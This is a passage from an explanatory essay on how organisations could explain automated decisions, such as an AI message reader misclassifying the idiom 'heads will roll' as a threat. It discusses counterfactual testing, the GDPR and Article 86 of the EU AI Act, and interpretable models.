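There are also too many alternatives to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a ten-word sentence has about 500,000 variants with one word replaced and more than 100 billion with two replaced. Most are nonsense. In 2021 Alexis Ross, Ana Marasović and Matthew Peters described a program, MiCE, that narrows the search. It blanks out the words that most affect a classifier's answer, has a language model fill the gaps, and looks for the fewest changes that produce a different answer. The resulting edits are short and fluent, but they can still be irrelevant to the person who asked.

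The smallest change that would have reversed the decision might be the removal of a comma. "We would have accepted you if you had left out the comma" would give the applicant excellent grounds for contesting the decision, because it shows that the decision was arbitrary. But she would learn almost nothing from it about how the model generally treats letters like hers. A tester would also have to run each version many times to make sure that the comma, and not chance, had changed the answer.

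A tester can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing in advance which details to change, such as the candles and the card in the cake case. The result is more useful than an explanation based on a comma, but it depends on the tester's common sense about what is relevant and could miss what actually influenced the model.

### "Heads will roll"

Suppose a company has a language model read its employees' messages. One employee writes to a colleague, "If the audit goes badly on Monday, heads will roll," meaning that people will lose their jobs. The model takes the phrase literally and classifies it as a threat of violence, and the software ends her contract without anyone reviewing the message. A dismissal has legal effects. She would be entitled to an explanation, and a court might well find that the company had no right to automate the dismissal at all.

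The company could start with its criteria. Its instructions to the model might define a threat as a statement that the writer intends to hurt someone. This definition belongs in the explanation because the employee could use it to argue that her message was not a threat. The definition alone would probably not satisfy the Court, because it leaves out why the software classified her message as one.

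An account of the mechanism would fail for a different reason. A complete list of the neurons involved would be like the detailed step-by-step description that the Court rejected. A shorter account might be that the layers which usually supply an idiom's figurative meaning had too little effect. That could help an engineer repair the model, but the employee would learn more from being told that the model had taken her phrase literally.

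The company might also show her examples, such as other messages the model classified as threats. She could then see that it regularly misreads idioms. The guidelines the Court cites recommend "real, tangible examples", though they mean examples of how a decision will affect the person. Her colleagues' messages contain their personal data, so the company might have to show them to a court or the data protection authority first. She would also have to work out the principle from the examples herself, and she might get it wrong.

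If the company prompted the model to explain its judgement, the model might generate a brief, clear explanation that the phrase describes beheading and that the message names a day. This would meet the requirement to describe what the software "actually applied" only if it were faithful, and models' explanations often are not. A company that passed on the explanation without testing it could end up in the same position as Dun & Bradstreet with its equal weighting.

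The company might instead write that employers have a duty to protect their staff from violence. That is a good reason to look for threats, but it would be just as true if the software had picked her name at random, so it cannot meet the test.

Tests with altered messages look more promising. The company could run the original message 20 times, then repeat this with the idiom in plain words, without the mention of Monday, and with the colleague's previous message included. Suppose the model reports a threat in 19 of the 20 original runs, and in 18 without "on Monday". It never does so when the message reads "people will get the sack", and does so only once when it also sees that the colleague had just asked who might be fired. The company could then write to her:

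> Our software read your message of 3 March without the messages before it. It classified "heads will roll" as a threat to hurt someone, and the company's rules led to automatic dismissal. It would almost certainly not have classified your message as a threat if you had written "people will get the sack", or if it had read your colleague's question.

This would plausibly meet the Court's test, particularly if the company added its definition of a threat. It is short, it describes what the software did with her data, and its claims about alternatives come from tests of the software itself. But the Court was considering a credit score, and only suggested that information about alternatives could be enough in that case. A court might not accept such information for free text, where the company chooses which alternatives to test and could leave out any with embarrassing results.

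The employee can also contest the dismissal with much less than this. Once she knows which message the software flagged and how it interpreted the message, she can reply that "heads will roll" is an idiom, and any English speaker can confirm this. CK could not have contested her score this way, because nobody can tell by intuition whether 36 points is correct. For common-sense judgements, a timely review by a person who knows the language may protect people better than a more detailed explanation.

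### When a manager signs the letter

It is less certain that the GDPR rules apply if the model only warns a manager, who then dismisses the employee, because Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in their legal opinion, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, that many lawyers thought the article did not apply if a person genuinely examined the case, even if that person tended to trust the machine too much. In 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed this gap by holding that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on it.

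Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes somewhat further. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. Someone affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that the article covers any use of a system that could by its nature substantially influence the result. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so it mainly fills gaps left by the GDPR.

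The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those for deciding on promotion and dismissal and for monitoring workers' behaviour (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The list would probably cover the company's message reader, but it would not cover a chatbot that advises a guest about cake.

It is hard to determine when people can start using this right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. An amending EU regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force a few days earlier and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. It did not postpone Article 86, so the right has formally applied since August. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. For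 the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, it is doubtful whether any system legally counts as high-risk for this purpose, so the right may have no practical effect.

If a high-risk system was already on the market before that date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the company installed its message reader in 2026 and never changed its design significantly, the dismissed employee might have no right under Article 86 even in 2028, though she would still have any rights the GDPR gives her.

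### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks explaining black boxes after the fact is the wrong aim for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a person affected by a decision cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

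Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read directly. One example is a list of rules, found by a computer in Florida court records, that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used, which can draw on more than a hundred items of information. A defendant can check every fact the list uses about him, and can object to being treated more harshly for being a young man.

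Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data organised into meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. If a lender's three-factor formula predicts as well as a neural network, the case for the formula is very strong, because the lender can derive the reasons for a refusal from the formula itself, as in the example above, without relying on a second program to guess them correctly.

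Messages, unlike tables, do not come in columns that each mean something. The simplest readable model for text gives each word a fixed number of points and adds them up. It can filter some kinds of spam, but it cannot distinguish "heads will roll" in a conversation about redundancies from the same words in a note left beside an axe. A builder could add an entry for the whole phrase and another for the axe, but would soon face the same endless exceptions as the builders of rule-based systems.

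Researchers have tried to combine readable decisions with the abilities of a network. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), by Chung-En Sun and colleagues, describes models that score a text on concepts with ordinary names, then classify it by a weighted sum of those scores. They came close to ordinary networks on standard tests, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. An auditor can read the weights and remove a concept that should not count. But a network still produces the scores, so if one of the concepts is "threatens violence", the misreading of "heads will roll" occurs in the scoring, which the auditor cannot read in the same way.

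Another approach makes the network simpler. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which almost all the weights were zero. They found small circuits that they could trace in full for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark. These models were much less efficient than ordinary ones, and the tasks were far easier than judging whether a colleague is joking. For judgements that depend on context and unstated customs, no readable model yet performs as well as the best language models.

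Rudin recommends that nobody use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well. No such model exists for the employee's message, so her recommendation does not rule out a language model. The company could still limit what the model decides. The model could flag possible threats, and a manager could read the whole conversation and ask the employee what she meant before deciding. Defenders of equal treatment for machines would point out that the manager might be no better than the model at explaining how she recognises a joke. But she could write down what the employee said, what she checked and why she decided to dismiss the employee or keep her, and the employee could challenge each point.
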